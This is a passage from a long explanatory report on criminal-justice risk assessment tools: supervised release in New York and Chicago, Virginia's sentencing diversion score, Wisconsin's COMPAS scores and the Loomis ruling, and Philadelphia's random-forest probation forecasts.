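The difference in warrants could plausibly range from 3.3 points worse for the phone group to 5.4 points better, so the trial rules out a large harm from dropping visits. One participant, whose employer was already unhappy with his attendance, said that three calls were far easier than three trips. The trial excluded people with gun charges and people who hadn't come to a first appointment within 30 days, so it can't show that phone calls are enough for people in the most difficulty. Many court hearings were virtual at the time, which made them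 easier to attend.

A strict reading of the legal standard supports assigning supervision to the people who would benefit from it. If a man has a 40 percent chance of missing court with or without weekly check-ins, there is no reason to require them, but a table that assigns supervision by score alone would still do so.

Skemer and Brennan interpret the earlier research much as the PSA's guidance does, concluding that supervision may help higher-risk people get to court, but not low-risk people, and that it doesn't reduce arrests. They also cite a study of four levels of supervision, from none to several meetings a month, in which the lighter levels did about as well as the heavier ones. This evidence partly supports Cook County's approach of supervising riskier people, but gives little support for supervising them more intensively.

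### Replacing jail or adding conditions

Critics of supervised release worry about "net-widening", which happens when a court supervises people whom it would otherwise have released without conditions. These people can then break rules they would not otherwise have had to follow. In New York, 41 percent of participants broke at least one condition, and the most common violation was a missed check-in, at 24 percent.

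The consequences of a missed check-in depend on the judge. Skemer and Brennan report that in Queens, staff had to notify the court if a client missed a check-in and couldn't be reached within 5 days in a felony case, or 21 days in most misdemeanor cases. The judge could then issue a warrant, set bail, order stricter supervision, or wait for the next hearing.

Supporters reply that the realistic alternative is jail. A participant in Manhattan told the MDRC researchers that he would choose the program even if he had to report five days a week. The evaluation partly supports both sides. Supervised release reduced money bail and release without conditions by comparable amounts, so for every participant who avoided bail, roughly one other gained conditions he would not otherwise have had.

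Rough arithmetic shows how much depends on that ratio. In 2015, 11 percent of New York defendants who had bail set could pay it at their first hearing, and more than 40 percent never could. The table applies those rates and the program's rate of missed check-ins to 100 participants.

| Of 100 participants | If 50 would have had bail | If 10 would have had bail |
|---|---|---|
| Spared at least some time in jail | 45 | 9 |
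| Spared jail for the whole case | 20 or more | 4 or more |
| Given conditions instead of none | 50 | 90 |
| Of these, miss a check-in | 12 | 22 |

With an even split, the program keeps far more people out of jail than it could send there, even if judges jailed everyone who missed a check-in. If only 10 of the 100 would have had bail, it would put more people in jail than it kept out once judges jailed more than about 40 percent of those who missed a check-in. The second case probably overstates violations, since people a judge would have released without conditions tend to be lower-risk and may miss fewer check-ins. It also leaves out the length of jail stays and the work hours lost by people who never miss an appointment.

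New York's evaluation measured the split while defense lawyers were still protecting low-risk clients from the program, a role they lost in 2020. Where the law no longer allows bail, supervised release can't replace it, so a judge who orders supervision for a shoplifter is usually adding conditions. Supporters can answer that the state might not have ended bail for these charges if judges had been left with no other option, and Zhou notes that they credit supportive supervision with making bail reform possible. The reform seems to have reduced rearrests. Davis Vanguard's *New York Bail Reform Reduces Recidivism, Study Finds* (2025) describes research by the Data Collaborative for Justice, which found that over 50 months, 57 percent of people released under the law in New York City were arrested again, compared with 66 percent under the old rules. The reductions were modest where judges could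 still set bail but used alternatives such as supervised release more often.

Judges may add conditions even when a person's risk score leads to a recommendation against them. In the Queens trial, 76 percent of people were recommended for release without conditions, but 46 percent of the sample were on the strictest of five levels of supervision. A staff member told the researchers that judges raise the level to "kind of cover themselves" in case something goes wrong. More than a third of the people in the trial faced violent felony charges, for which judges could often still set bail, and some of them might have gone to jail without the program, so the 76 percent doesn't measure net-widening.

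In Chicago, volunteers from the Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice (2026), an advocacy group, watched detention hearings. About 30 percent of defendants had low scores that pointed to release with limited conditions, but judges ordered jail or electronic monitoring for 80 percent of them. Defendants at detention hearings probably face more serious charges than most, so the figure can't represent all of the city's courts. Illinois has tried to limit monitoring directly through a recent law that sets a higher standard for ordering it and makes courts review defendants' conditions every 60 days, according to Chicago Appleseed's *Impact of the Pretrial Fairness Act on Electronic Monitoring in Cook County*.

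### Data that would settle the question

To find out which effect is larger, a court would need records of everyone it arraigns, including people it jails and people it releases without conditions. If supervision replaces jail, the share of people in jail should fall as the program grows, while the share released without conditions stays about the same. If supervision goes to people who would otherwise have been released without conditions, the share released that way should fall and the share in jail should barely change. The court would have to compare people with similar charges and scores, because a change in whom police arrest could produce either pattern. Cook County's reanalysis can't show which effect is larger because it left out everyone in jail.

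The court would also have to record why people return to jail. It could then subtract the days people spend in jail only for missed check-ins from the days in jail the program prevents.

A randomized trial could test the effect of supervision itself. Among defendants a judge is willing to release either way, the court could assign half to supervision and half to text reminders alone. The Queens trial had no reminders-only group, since everyone in it had check-ins. Judges who order supervision to protect themselves may not agree to random assignment.

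New York might be able to learn something without their agreement by comparing people who score 18 on the city's current release assessment with people who score 19, much as MDRC compared people on either side of the old cutoff. The assessment runs from 1 to 25, and everyone who scores 19 or more gets a recommendation of release without conditions. Below 19, the recommendation also depends on the charge. The comparison works only if the recommendation changes what judges do. In the Queens trial, 73 percent of the people with scores were at 19 or above and on supervision anyway, so the difference at the cutoff may be too small to reveal much.

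## Diversion from prison in Virginia

New York's supervised release added conditions for many people whom judges would otherwise have released without any. In principle, Virginia's sentencing score avoids this because probation officers and prosecutors fill it in only for people for whom the state's sentencing guidelines already recommend jail or prison. A low score adds a milder option to the recommendation.

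Virginia's risk score came out of a 1994 law that abolished parole, required people to serve at least 85 percent of their sentences, and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. The state needed prison beds for the longer terms, so it set a goal of moving 25 percent of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison and into other sanctions. It assigned the new Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission to find the lowest-risk people. According to the commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), pilot courts began using its instrument in 1997, and a revised version went statewide in July 2002.

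### The score and the checkbox

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes the statewide version. The commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders who had been free in the community to find what predicted a new felony conviction within three years. It assigned points for the type of offense, additional offenses, age, gender, recent arrests, past felony convictions, past incarceration, and being unemployed or unmarried.

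Only people convicted of a drug, larceny or fraud felony could get a score. They were ineligible if they had a violent conviction, if they had sold a large quantity of cocaine, or if their offense carried a mandatory minimum sentence.

The commission chose a cutoff meant to pick out the 25 percent with the lowest risk, and raised it by three points in 2004. If a person scores below the cutoff, a box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" is ticked on the cover sheet of the guidelines. The recommendation means probation or a shorter term in jail for someone facing more than a year in prison, and probation or another sanction without jail time for someone facing a year or less in jail.

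The box puts little pressure on judges. Virginia's guidelines are voluntary, but a judge who departs from them must give a written reason. When the box is ticked, both an alternative sanction and the original jail or prison term count as following the guidelines, so a judge can ignore the recommendation without explaining why.

### What judges did with the recommendation

Stevenson and Doleac matched the commission's records of felony sentences to court records to learn defendants' race and gender. They first compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it, much as MDRC did in New York. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The ticked box therefore changed sentences, but judges diverted only 44 percent of the people it was ticked for.

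Stevenson and Doleac (2023) estimated the effect on all eligible defendants by comparing sentences in the two years before July 2002 with those in the two years after. They used felony defendants who weren't eligible for the score to account for other changes over the same period. Their estimates, reported in the article's *Online Appendix*, are based on 64,675 cases. The state had adopted the tool to reduce incarceration, but the share of eligible people sent to jail or prison rose by 1 percentage point, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 2.7. Sentence length and new felony convictions also rose slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance.

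Both results could be true if judges with scores were harsher on people without a recommendation. Suppose the tool recommends diversion for 50 of every 100 eligible people. Judges diverted 44 percent of those with a recommendation and 16 percent of those without one, which would be 22 and 8 people, or 30 in total. If judges without scores would have diverted 19 and 11 people from the same groups, the total would also be 30, but the tool would have led judges to divert three more people with a recommendation and three fewer without one. Stevenson and Doleac found signs of this pattern in sentences, which fell by about 7 percent for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10 percent for the fifth with the highest.

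The guidelines didn't call for harsher sentences when the box was empty. But a judge or prosecutor can draw conclusions about anyone missing from a list of people who deserve leniency. Prosecutors could do this during plea negotiations because the score was available then.

Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only raise the top of the recommended sentence range, for people with high scores. Yet after the state adopted it, the share of people convicted of rape who were incarcerated fell by 5 percentage points, and their sentences became about 24 percent shorter. Several judges told the researchers that a low score made it easier to defend a lenient sentence if the person later committed another crime. This explanation is plausible for rape cases, where judges can lose their jobs over a lenient sentence. That protection may matter less in shoplifting cases, where few people outside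 the courtroom will notice the sentence.

Judges seem to have lost interest in the nonviolent score fairly quickly. The difference in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. One judge told interviewers that using the score was like going to psychics. Stevenson and Doleac cite a survey in which only half of Virginia judges said they always or almost always considered the score, and 38 percent said they relied mainly on their own experience.

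### Whether the judges were right to doubt it

The score sorts people by risk, but weakly. When a person who was later convicted of a felony is compared with one who wasn't, the first has the higher score 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model that used many more facts about each person, and its figure was 59 percent, so adding up points on a worksheet predicted risk about as well as the records allowed. They think the score's figure is low partly because the people in the group are already similar, all having committed a nonviolent felony and no violent one.

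Among people whom judges had not incarcerated, those the tool placed in the riskiest tenth had a reconviction rate about 14 percentage points higher than those in the least risky tenth. That difference is enough to choose a group for diversion, but it is little help in predicting what an individual defendant will do.

Diversion may also have increased crime. People just above the cutoff, who were incarcerated more often and for longer, were 8 percentage points less likely than those just below it to face a new felony charge within three years of sentencing, and 6 points less likely within seven years. The true effect is probably smaller, since judges incarcerated only 6 percent more of them and there was no clear difference in new felony convictions. Still, the results for this group don't support the idea that jail causes more crime than it prevents.

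### Youth as a risk and as a reason for mercy

Young people reoffend more often, so nearly every risk tool adds points for youth. On Virginia's original scale, being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier terms in jail or prison added 9. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, attribute to age about 60 percent of the violent reoffending score in COMPAS, another risk tool. According to Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018), they also reviewed seven public tools, all of which gave youth at least as much weight as criminal history.

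Judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. A 19-year-old is more impulsive than a 40-year-old and more easily led astray by friends, so many people think he deserves less blame. He is also likely to grow out of crime. A judge can believe both that he is more likely to be arrested again and that he deserves less punishment, but the score measures only his likelihood of arrest. If a judge sees just a final number from a proprietary tool, she may not realize how much of it comes from his age, and may punish him for being young.

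Among people with the same risk score and recommended sentence, Virginia judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23 than older people, whether or not the box recommending diversion was ticked. They also diverted women and unemployed people more often, though unemployment added points to the score. Stevenson and Doleac checked whether the judges were acting on information about risk that the score had missed, but their own risk model didn't explain the departures from the score, so mercy seems the better explanation.

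Compared with older people, young people still became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated after the state adopted the score, and their sentences became about 12 percent longer. The researchers then simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation for diversion. The table gives changes in the share of people incarcerated, in percentage points.

| | What happened | No jail or prison for anyone recommended | 12 months in jail for those facing prison, none for the rest |
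|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone eligible | +1.0 | −19.3 | −7.3 |
| Under 23, compared with older people | +4 | +12.1 | +7.6 |
| Black, compared with white | About 0 | +3.4 | −0.2 |

The state would have met its goal of reducing incarceration if judges had followed the tool's recommendations, and most easily if they had used no jail at all. But most of the people spared incarceration would have been older. In the simulation without jail, nobody's sentence gets longer, and young people benefit less than older people only because the tool recommends so few of them for diversion.

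Stevenson and Doleac (2024) treat this as a trade-off between less incarceration and harsher treatment of the young. They also think the trade-off helps explain why the score didn't reduce crime. If judges won't lock up young people for being young, a tool that relies heavily on age can't do much to improve their decisions. The commission could have left age out when it set the cutoff, with some loss of accuracy, or used a more generous cutoff for people under 23.

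Youth adds points to the risk score, which hurts young defendants under Virginia's rule because it favors people with low scores for diversion from prison. If a court used the same score to allocate places in a treatment program, giving priority to people with high scores as the risk principle recommends, those points would improve a 20-year-old's chance of getting a place.

### Race

Race is not an input to the score, but among people with the same recommended sentence, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to be rated low-risk. The gap came mostly from differences in past incarceration, employment, gender and marriage. Judges added to the disparity, with Black defendants getting sentences about 12 percent longer than others who had the same score, recommended sentence and judge.

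Despite this, Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities across the state, probably because judges had already been sentencing Black defendants more harshly before 2002. They could not rule out a moderate increase. Among the half of judges whose sentences changed most at the cutoff, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17 percent relative to white defendants'. This measure of which judges used the score most is noisy, and the researchers call the result a red flag and hesitate to generalize from it. The result is a reason to be careful about making judges follow the score more closely as a remedy. The last column of the table suggests that the effect on racial disparities depends heavily on the size of the reward for a low score.

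### The tool today

Virginia still uses the score. After a study of recidivism between 2010 and 2012, the commission replaced the single instrument with two, one for drug offenders and one for larceny and fraud, because separate tools predicted recidivism better. The new versions dropped employment and marital status. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the revision changed incarceration, sentence length, racial disparities or recidivism.

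In the 2025 fiscal year, probation officers and prosecutors scored 4,225 eligible people, and the tool recommended 49 percent of them for an alternative. Judges gave alternatives to 49.3 percent of the people recommended, or about 1,020 people. That is 24 percent of everyone scored, close to the 25 percent the legislature asked for in 1994.

The score can't be credited with all of those diversions. Judges were already keeping at least a fifth of eligible people out of jail and prison before 2002, and early evidence suggests that the tool changed who got leniency but not how many people did. No one has repeated the before-and-after comparison for recent years, so the effect could be larger now. The commission could measure the current effect by leaving the box off the cover sheet in a random sample of cases and comparing the sentences with those in other cases.

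The alternatives themselves are mostly ordinary. Some people received more than one, so the shares below add up to more than 100 percent.

| Sanction | Share of people diverted in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Supervised probation | About half |
| Jail instead of prison | 33.0% |
| Substance abuse treatment | 27.9% |
| Local community corrections programs | 4.0% |
| State Community Corrections Alternative Program | 2.6% |
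| Recovery court | 2.2% |

A third of the people counted as diverted still went to jail, for less than a year. That benefits someone who was facing three years in prison, but jail is very different from treatment. The dedicated programs at the bottom of the table reached fewer than one in ten.

Part of the reason is that many judges have few alternatives to prison to offer. The Equal Justice Initiative, a legal nonprofit, reports that some Virginia judges said no diversion programs were available to them, and others said nobody had trained them to use the tool. Stevenson and Doleac cite research by the law professor Brandon Garrett and colleagues that suggests judges are more likely to divert low-risk people in counties that have an alternative such as mental health treatment.

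*Assessing Risk*, a 2019 article in the journal Judicature, notes that the 2017 revision of the Model Penal Code, an influential set of model criminal laws, urged courts to use risk scores to divert lower-risk defendants. Virginia had been trying that for 15 years by then. Its legislature could require judges to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, as they already must when they depart from the guidelines. That would probably raise the share of recommendations they follow above 49 percent. But *Judging Risk*, a law review article, argues that risk assessment won't reduce mass incarceration unless lawmakers regulate how judges use it, and regulation alone wouldn't create places in drug programs. In a county without a program, a judge who agrees that a woman convicted of her third drug offense shouldn't go to prison can choose between probation, which may include no treatment,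 and a few months in jail.

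## Wisconsin's COMPAS scores and the Loomis ruling

Judges in Wisconsin have received scores from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which a private company built to help corrections staff plan supervision and treatment. Virginia's sentencing commission, by contrast, designed its score for judges.

### How COMPAS reached the courtroom

Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections program in Michigan, founded Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, in 1989. According to *Machine Bias*, the 2016 ProPublica article that started the dispute over racial bias in the scores, COMPAS uses 137 questions that defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. It rates people on risk and on nearly two dozen needs, such as substance abuse and social isolation.

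Wisconsin's corrections department adopted COMPAS statewide in 2012. That year one of its officials described the system as a "giant correctional pinball machine" in which staff could use the scores at every decision point, including sentencing. The department began attaching COMPAS results to presentence reports, which corrections staff write for the judge about a convicted person's history and circumstances.

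The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) quotes the department's instructions to judges in one presentence report. Judges were to use the scores to identify people who need interventions and the problems that conditions of supervision should address. The scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should be incarcerated.

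Other states had started in much the same way. Collins (2018) reports in *Punishing Risk*, a Georgetown Law Journal article, that ten jurisdictions had brought risk scores into sentencing by 2010, mainly to set conditions of probation. But most states that give judges scores don't restrict how judges use them.

The criminologist Edward Latessa, who developed Ohio's risk tool, told ProPublica that a high score means a person on probation will probably fail without a lot of services. A judge with plenty of treatment places can respond by ordering treatment, but a judge with none may take the same score as evidence that probation won't work.

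### Paul Zilly's sentence

In February 2013, Paul Zilly came before Judge James Babler in Barron County, Wisconsin, for stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. Zilly had a long-standing methamphetamine habit and had relapsed before the thefts. The prosecutor and the defense had agreed on a year in county jail, followed by supervision. But Babler had seen Zilly's COMPAS results, which showed a high risk of violent recidivism and a medium risk of general recidivism, and called them "about as bad as it could be." He rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

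A person can get a high rating for violence without having been violent. Wisconsin's corrections department explains that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested early in life and has failed on supervision will score medium or high even without a violent offense. A high rating also doesn't mean that violence is likely, because the rating compares a person with a reference group. Someone can rank near the top for a crime that few people in the group commit. When ProPublica checked COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, only 20 percent of the people the tool flagged for violent crime went on to commit one within two years.

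Zilly's public defender appealed and called Brennan as a witness. Brennan testified that he hadn't designed COMPAS for sentencing and had wanted "to stay away from the courts," because he was interested in reducing crime and not in punishment. He had gradually softened as he realized how many decisions courts make, but he still disliked basing a decision on COMPAS alone. In November 2013 Babler cut the prison term to 18 months. He said that without the score, he would probably have given 18 months in the first place.

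By Judge Babler's own estimate, the score added six months to Zilly's sentence. It explains only part of the gap between the plea deal and the original sentence, because Babler would probably have gone beyond the agreed year anyway. His estimate is also a guess about his own thinking, made after the tool's creator had testified against using it in sentencing.

### What Loomis argued

In August 2013 Judge Scott Horne of La Crosse County sentenced Eric Loomis. Prosecutors said Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied this, saying he drove the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to consider them.

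COMPAS rated Loomis high-risk on all three of its recidivism scales (pretrial, general and violent). Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and the risk tools, which he said suggested Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend." He imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision. ProPublica reported a prison term of eight and a half years, but the confinement terms listed in the ruling add up to six.

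In *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, Loomis's lawyer, Rosenberg (2015), argued that using the assessment at sentencing violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. He objected only to the use of the risk scores at sentencing, not to the needs ratings. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three of his claims.

Loomis argued, among other things, that he couldn't check whether the information used to sentence him was accurate, because Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret. The court answered that he could check the report's 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, which included 12 earlier arrests, and could argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. This only partly answers his claim, because he could have found a miscounted arrest but couldn't have learned whether correcting it would change his score. The justices didn't know either, and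 Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that they had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had also turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief explaining it.

Loomis also claimed a right to an individualized sentence. His expert witness compared COMPAS to how car insurers sort drivers into groups. The justices agreed that a sentence determined by a score would raise constitutional problems, but thought a score considered alongside other facts gave the judge more complete information.

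Finally, Loomis objected that the scores took gender into account. He thought COMPAS treated gender as a cause of crime, while the state said it only compared men with men and women with women. The Wisconsin court accepted the use of gender because men reoffend more often than women on average, so a tool that ignored it would misjudge both. But a generalization can be unconstitutional even if it's accurate. In 1976 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21, although the state had statistics to support the difference. The Court based that decision on equal protection, a constitutional guarantee that Loomis hadn't invoked, so the Wisconsin justices didn't decide whether COMPAS violates it.

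### Where the court drew the line

The ruling allows judges to consider COMPAS for some purposes and forbids it for others.

| A judge may use the score to help | A judge may not use the score to |
|---|---|
| Divert low-risk people from prison | Decide whether someone is incarcerated |
| Assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community | Settle that question on the score alone |
| Set conditions of supervision and respond to violations | Decide how severe a sentence is |

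The conditions include drug testing, electronic monitoring, reporting requirements and treatment. The justices reasoned that the score is a poor guide to the length of a sentence because COMPAS deals with treatment needs and the risk of reoffending, while a sentence is also meant to punish and deter. A judge who considers the score must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

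The court required presentence reports with COMPAS scores to warn judges that Northpointe keeps its method secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority defendants as high-risk. The reports must also explain that nobody had yet tested COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers intended it for corrections decisions, not sentencing. A judge may find these warnings hard to act on. For example, a judge who knows that a score might be too high because the defendant is Black still doesn't know how much to discount it. Abrahamson would also have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

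The permitted and forbidden uses overlap. In Virginia, the guidelines have already recommended jail or prison before anyone calculates a score. Horne had no such recommendation to start from. He had to choose between probation and prison, and he gave the score as one reason for choosing prison.

Suppose that after seeing COMPAS scores, a Wisconsin judge gives probation to 10 low-risk people she would otherwise have sent to prison, and sends to prison 10 high-risk people she would otherwise have given probation. The Loomis ruling permits the first change and forbids the second. But in all 20 cases she can truthfully say that the score helped her assess whether the person could be supervised safely, which is a permitted use. Nobody records what she would have done without the scores, so an appeals court can't tell which sentences the scores changed.

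The justices concluded that Horne had given COMPAS little or no weight in sentencing Loomis, relying on his statement at a later hearing that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it. Loomis's lawyer had conceded that he wouldn't be challenging the sentence if Horne had never mentioned the score. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. In practice the rule seems to protect a defendant mainly when a judge admits that the score changed the sentence, as Babler did. A judge who lists several other reasons is unlikely to be reversed.

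### Whether judges can keep to it

Psychologists have found that people shift their estimates toward a number they have just seen, even an arbitrary one. This effect, called anchoring, can occur even when people don't trust the number. Collins cites two studies that suggest risk scores have a similar influence. The law professor Sonja Starr gave 83 criminal law students a hypothetical case, and the prediction they saw affected the sentence they thought appropriate. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission found that risk information also influenced judges, probation officers and lawyers. Starr's study was informal, and sentences in an exercise have no real consequences.

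Evidence from real courts is more mixed. Scores did affect decisions in Virginia and in the Utah bail trial, sometimes in the defendant's favor, but Virginia's judges seem to have also used them in ways that officials did not intend.

None of these studies tested the Loomis warnings. Wisconsin may have the data for such a test, because the state stopped including scores in presentence reports while the case was pending. A researcher could compare sentences before, during and after that pause for people with similar crimes and records. If high-risk people got longer sentences only when judges could see their scores, that would suggest judges were using the scores to decide sentence length, which Loomis prohibits.

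Judges also have a reason to follow a high score, because people will blame a judge who ignores one if the defendant commits another crime. If the judge instead imprisons someone who would never have reoffended, no one can discover the mistake.

Judges may find it easier to use risk scores as intended when they are deciding about services. In Napa County, California, the probation department uses risk assessments to suggest a probation or treatment plan. Judge Mark Boessenecker told ProPublica that this helps because treatment places are scarce, and it would be foolish to give one to a person who doesn't need it. But he warns other judges not to read the score as a measure of how dangerous someone is. He said a man who had molested a child every day for a year might score low because he has a job, while a homeless drunk would score high.

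### The argument of *Punishing Risk*

Collins compares using risk scores at sentencing to prescribing drugs off-label, for conditions regulators haven't approved them to treat. She acknowledges that off-label drugs often help patients, so the comparison alone doesn't show that judges should avoid the scores. She objects because the same score has the opposite effect in a courtroom from the one it has in a corrections office.

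Under the risk-needs-responsivity doctrine, a high score is a reason to spend more on a person's rehabilitation, and a low score means few services. At sentencing, a high score becomes a reason to imprison the person rather than attempt rehabilitation in the community, while a low score can lead to probation with treatment. The people the tool's designers most wanted to help are then the most likely to go to prison.

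Mistakes also do more harm at sentencing. Suppose judges add six months, as Babler did, to the sentences of 100 people whom COMPAS rates high-risk for violence, and that 20 percent of them would have committed a violent crime within two years, as in Broward County. The other 80 would serve a total of 40 extra years. If a probation office instead assigned all 100 to anger-management classes, those 80 people would take up places and lose some time. According to Collins, designers deliberately made the tools overestimate risk, because a crime by someone rated low-risk does more visible damage than an unnecessary restriction. Overestimating may be sensible for assigning classes, but it also affects prison decisions when judges use the same scores.

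The facts these tools use also differ from those that matter for punishment. Most tools omit the crime for which the person is being sentenced, because its seriousness doesn't predict reoffending. Many count any new arrest as reoffending, however minor, so a person can be high-risk without being dangerous. They also often use gender, schooling or employment, and Collins thinks nobody should be punished for these. She relies on the U.S. Supreme Court's 2017 decision in Buck v. Davis, which overturned a death sentence after an expert told the jury that being Black made the defendant statistically more likely to be violent. The court held that the law punishes people for what they do, not who they are. Collins accepts that some of the same facts may be legitimate in corrections, where staff need to know about a person's schooling and work to place them in a job-training course.

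Collins's prediction that scores could increase incarceration gets little support from Virginia, where the share of eligible people whom judges incarcerated barely changed. But Virginia wrote its rule to favor leniency, and her concern applies more strongly in states where judges can use a score to justify either a harsher or a more lenient sentence.

### The case for scores at sentencing

In *Risk Redux* (2013), John Monahan, who studies how courts use behavioral science, and the psychologist Jennifer Skeem describe a return to risk assessment after almost four decades of "just deserts," the view that a sentence should match the crime and ignore what the offender may do next. They are among the best-known defenders of considering risk in sentencing.

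The defenders' main argument is that judges predict anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court said in 1976 that anyone who sets a sentence must predict the convicted person's probable conduct. A statistical estimate that a defense lawyer can see and challenge may be better than a judge's hunch. Monahan thinks it may also do more to reduce racial and economic disparities than hunches or heavy reliance on criminal history. Collins replies that judges get both the score and, in the presentence report, the criminal record that went into it, so a defendant with a long record is penalized twice.

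The Wisconsin Supreme Court quotes Monahan and Skeem as saying that judges shouldn't use risk to give anyone "more time than they morally deserve." According to Collins, they suggest that the judge first decide on a range of sentences that would not be undeserved, and only then use the risk score to choose within it.

This would prevent some abuses, but probably not what happened to Zilly. A judge could reasonably think that anything from 12 to 24 months was fair for his thefts. He would then get 12 months with a low score and 24 with a high one, and neither sentence would exceed what he deserved. The score would still have determined how severe his sentence was, which the Loomis ruling forbids.

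The disagreement is therefore about whether two people who committed the same crime and are equally to blame may serve different terms because of what similar people have tended to do. Collins says no, even if judges use scores only to shorten sentences, because the people who benefit will mostly be those who had better schools, jobs and neighborhoods. This part of her argument is less convincing, because if a low score spares one person prison and nobody else serves longer, withholding the benefit hurts that person and helps no one. Her objection is much stronger if judges become harsher toward everyone else, as some seem to have done in Virginia.

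Some other authorities have been more permissive than Wisconsin's court. In July 2017 Kansas began using risk scores to cap sentences for juveniles convicted of felonies, at 15 months for low or moderate scores and 18 months for high ones. The 2017 revision of the Model Penal Code recommends diverting low-risk people but also permits longer sentences for high-risk people, though its drafters say they don't encourage them. Indiana's Supreme Court took a position closer to Wisconsin's in 2010, allowing judges to use scores to decide how a person serves a sentence but not its total length.

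### Prison for breaking the conditions

A high score can also lead to prison even when the judge uses it only as the Loomis ruling allows. If the judge uses it to set stricter probation conditions, the person has more rules to break, as defendants on supervised release do. Collins cites research that warns of this pattern, and notes that some states let probation officers impose short jail or prison terms for violations without asking a judge.

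The court listed "responses to violations" among the permitted uses, so a judge can consult the score again after a missed appointment. The justices didn't say whether those responses could include prison. Their rule that a score can't decide whether someone is incarcerated was about sentencing, and a person on probation has already been sentenced.

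## Probation in Philadelphia

Philadelphia has tested whether stricter probation sends more people to jail. Since 2009 the city's Adult Probation and Parole Department has used forecasts of whether each person will commit a new crime to decide how closely to supervise them. Criminologists at the University of Pennsylvania have worked with the department on randomized trials of lighter supervision, heavier supervision and therapy.

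Before Philadelphia's probation department used risk forecasts, most people on probation got the same supervision whatever their record. Officers were supposed to see each client once a month for 10 to 15 minutes, or about two and a half hours a year. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism Risk*, the department's leaders wanted to concentrate on the people most likely to commit violence.

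### How the forecast works

*Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) describes the department's third model, adopted in 2011. The model is a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. To build each tree, a computer starts with records of past probation cases and picks three facts at random, such as age and the number of past jail stays. It splits the cases using whichever of the three best separates people with different outcomes. It then repeats the process on each resulting group, again picking three facts at random, until only a few cases remain in each group.

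Philadelphia's model has 500 decision trees. When someone reports to the probation office, software runs the person's record through all of them, and each tree gives one of three forecasts. High risk means a charge within two years for murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime. Moderate risk means only lesser charges in that time, and low risk means no charges. The model assigns the most common forecast, and a tie goes to the higher risk.

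The model uses twelve predictors. Past stays in the county jail matter most to its overall accuracy, followed by a group that includes zip code, age and the time since the last serious charge. All the criminal records come from Philadelphia, so someone who usually commits crimes in the suburbs can look low-risk. The department's leaders insisted on including three predictors that barely improved the forecast, one of them about juvenile offenses, because they expected to have to defend the model to other officials. A defense lawyer can work out by hand what one old charge added to a Public Safety Assessment score, but nobody can do that with this model, which has 8.74 million branching points.

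### How the department weighed errors

A forecast can miss someone who goes on to commit a serious crime, or it can lead to unnecessary close supervision. The department's leaders told the researchers that the first mistake was ten times worse. Taken literally, that means closely supervising anyone whose chance of a serious charge is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. About 10 percent of all new cases led to a serious charge, so the average case was above that threshold. The resulting model put far more people in the high-risk group than the department could handle.

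The department had room for about 15 percent of its cases at that level. After several attempts, the researchers settled on a ratio of about 2.6, which corresponds to a chance of roughly 28 percent. So the number of officers affected the weight given to a missed crime more than anyone's opinion of how bad such a crime is did.

Barnes and Hyatt tested the model on 15,088 cases from 2001, which they had not used to build it. The table shows what happened within two years.

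| Forecast | Cases | Serious charge | Lesser charge only | No new charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 2,253 | 21% | 34% | 45% |
| Moderate risk | 3,961 | 11% | 41% | 48% |
| Low risk | 8,874 | 5% | 20% | 75% |

High-risk people were about four times as likely as low-risk people to face a serious charge, but most high-risk people didn't face one. The high-risk group included only 35 percent of the people who did, a share called the model's recall. The low-risk group was so much larger that it produced 443 serious charges, nearly as many as the high-risk group's 472.

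The model scored better on the 2002 to 2007 cases used to build it, where 38 percent of its high-risk forecasts were correct and its recall was 61 percent. Barnes and Hyatt suggest that the 2001 cases were somewhat different. Another possible reason is that more than a third of the people in the 2002 to 2007 data appeared more than once, so the researchers may have partly tested the model on people whose other cases helped build it.

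Some predictions that at first appeared wrong came true later. After eight years, 45 percent of the high-risk group in the 2001 data had a serious charge, compared with 14 percent of the low-risk group.

### Fewer visits for low-risk people

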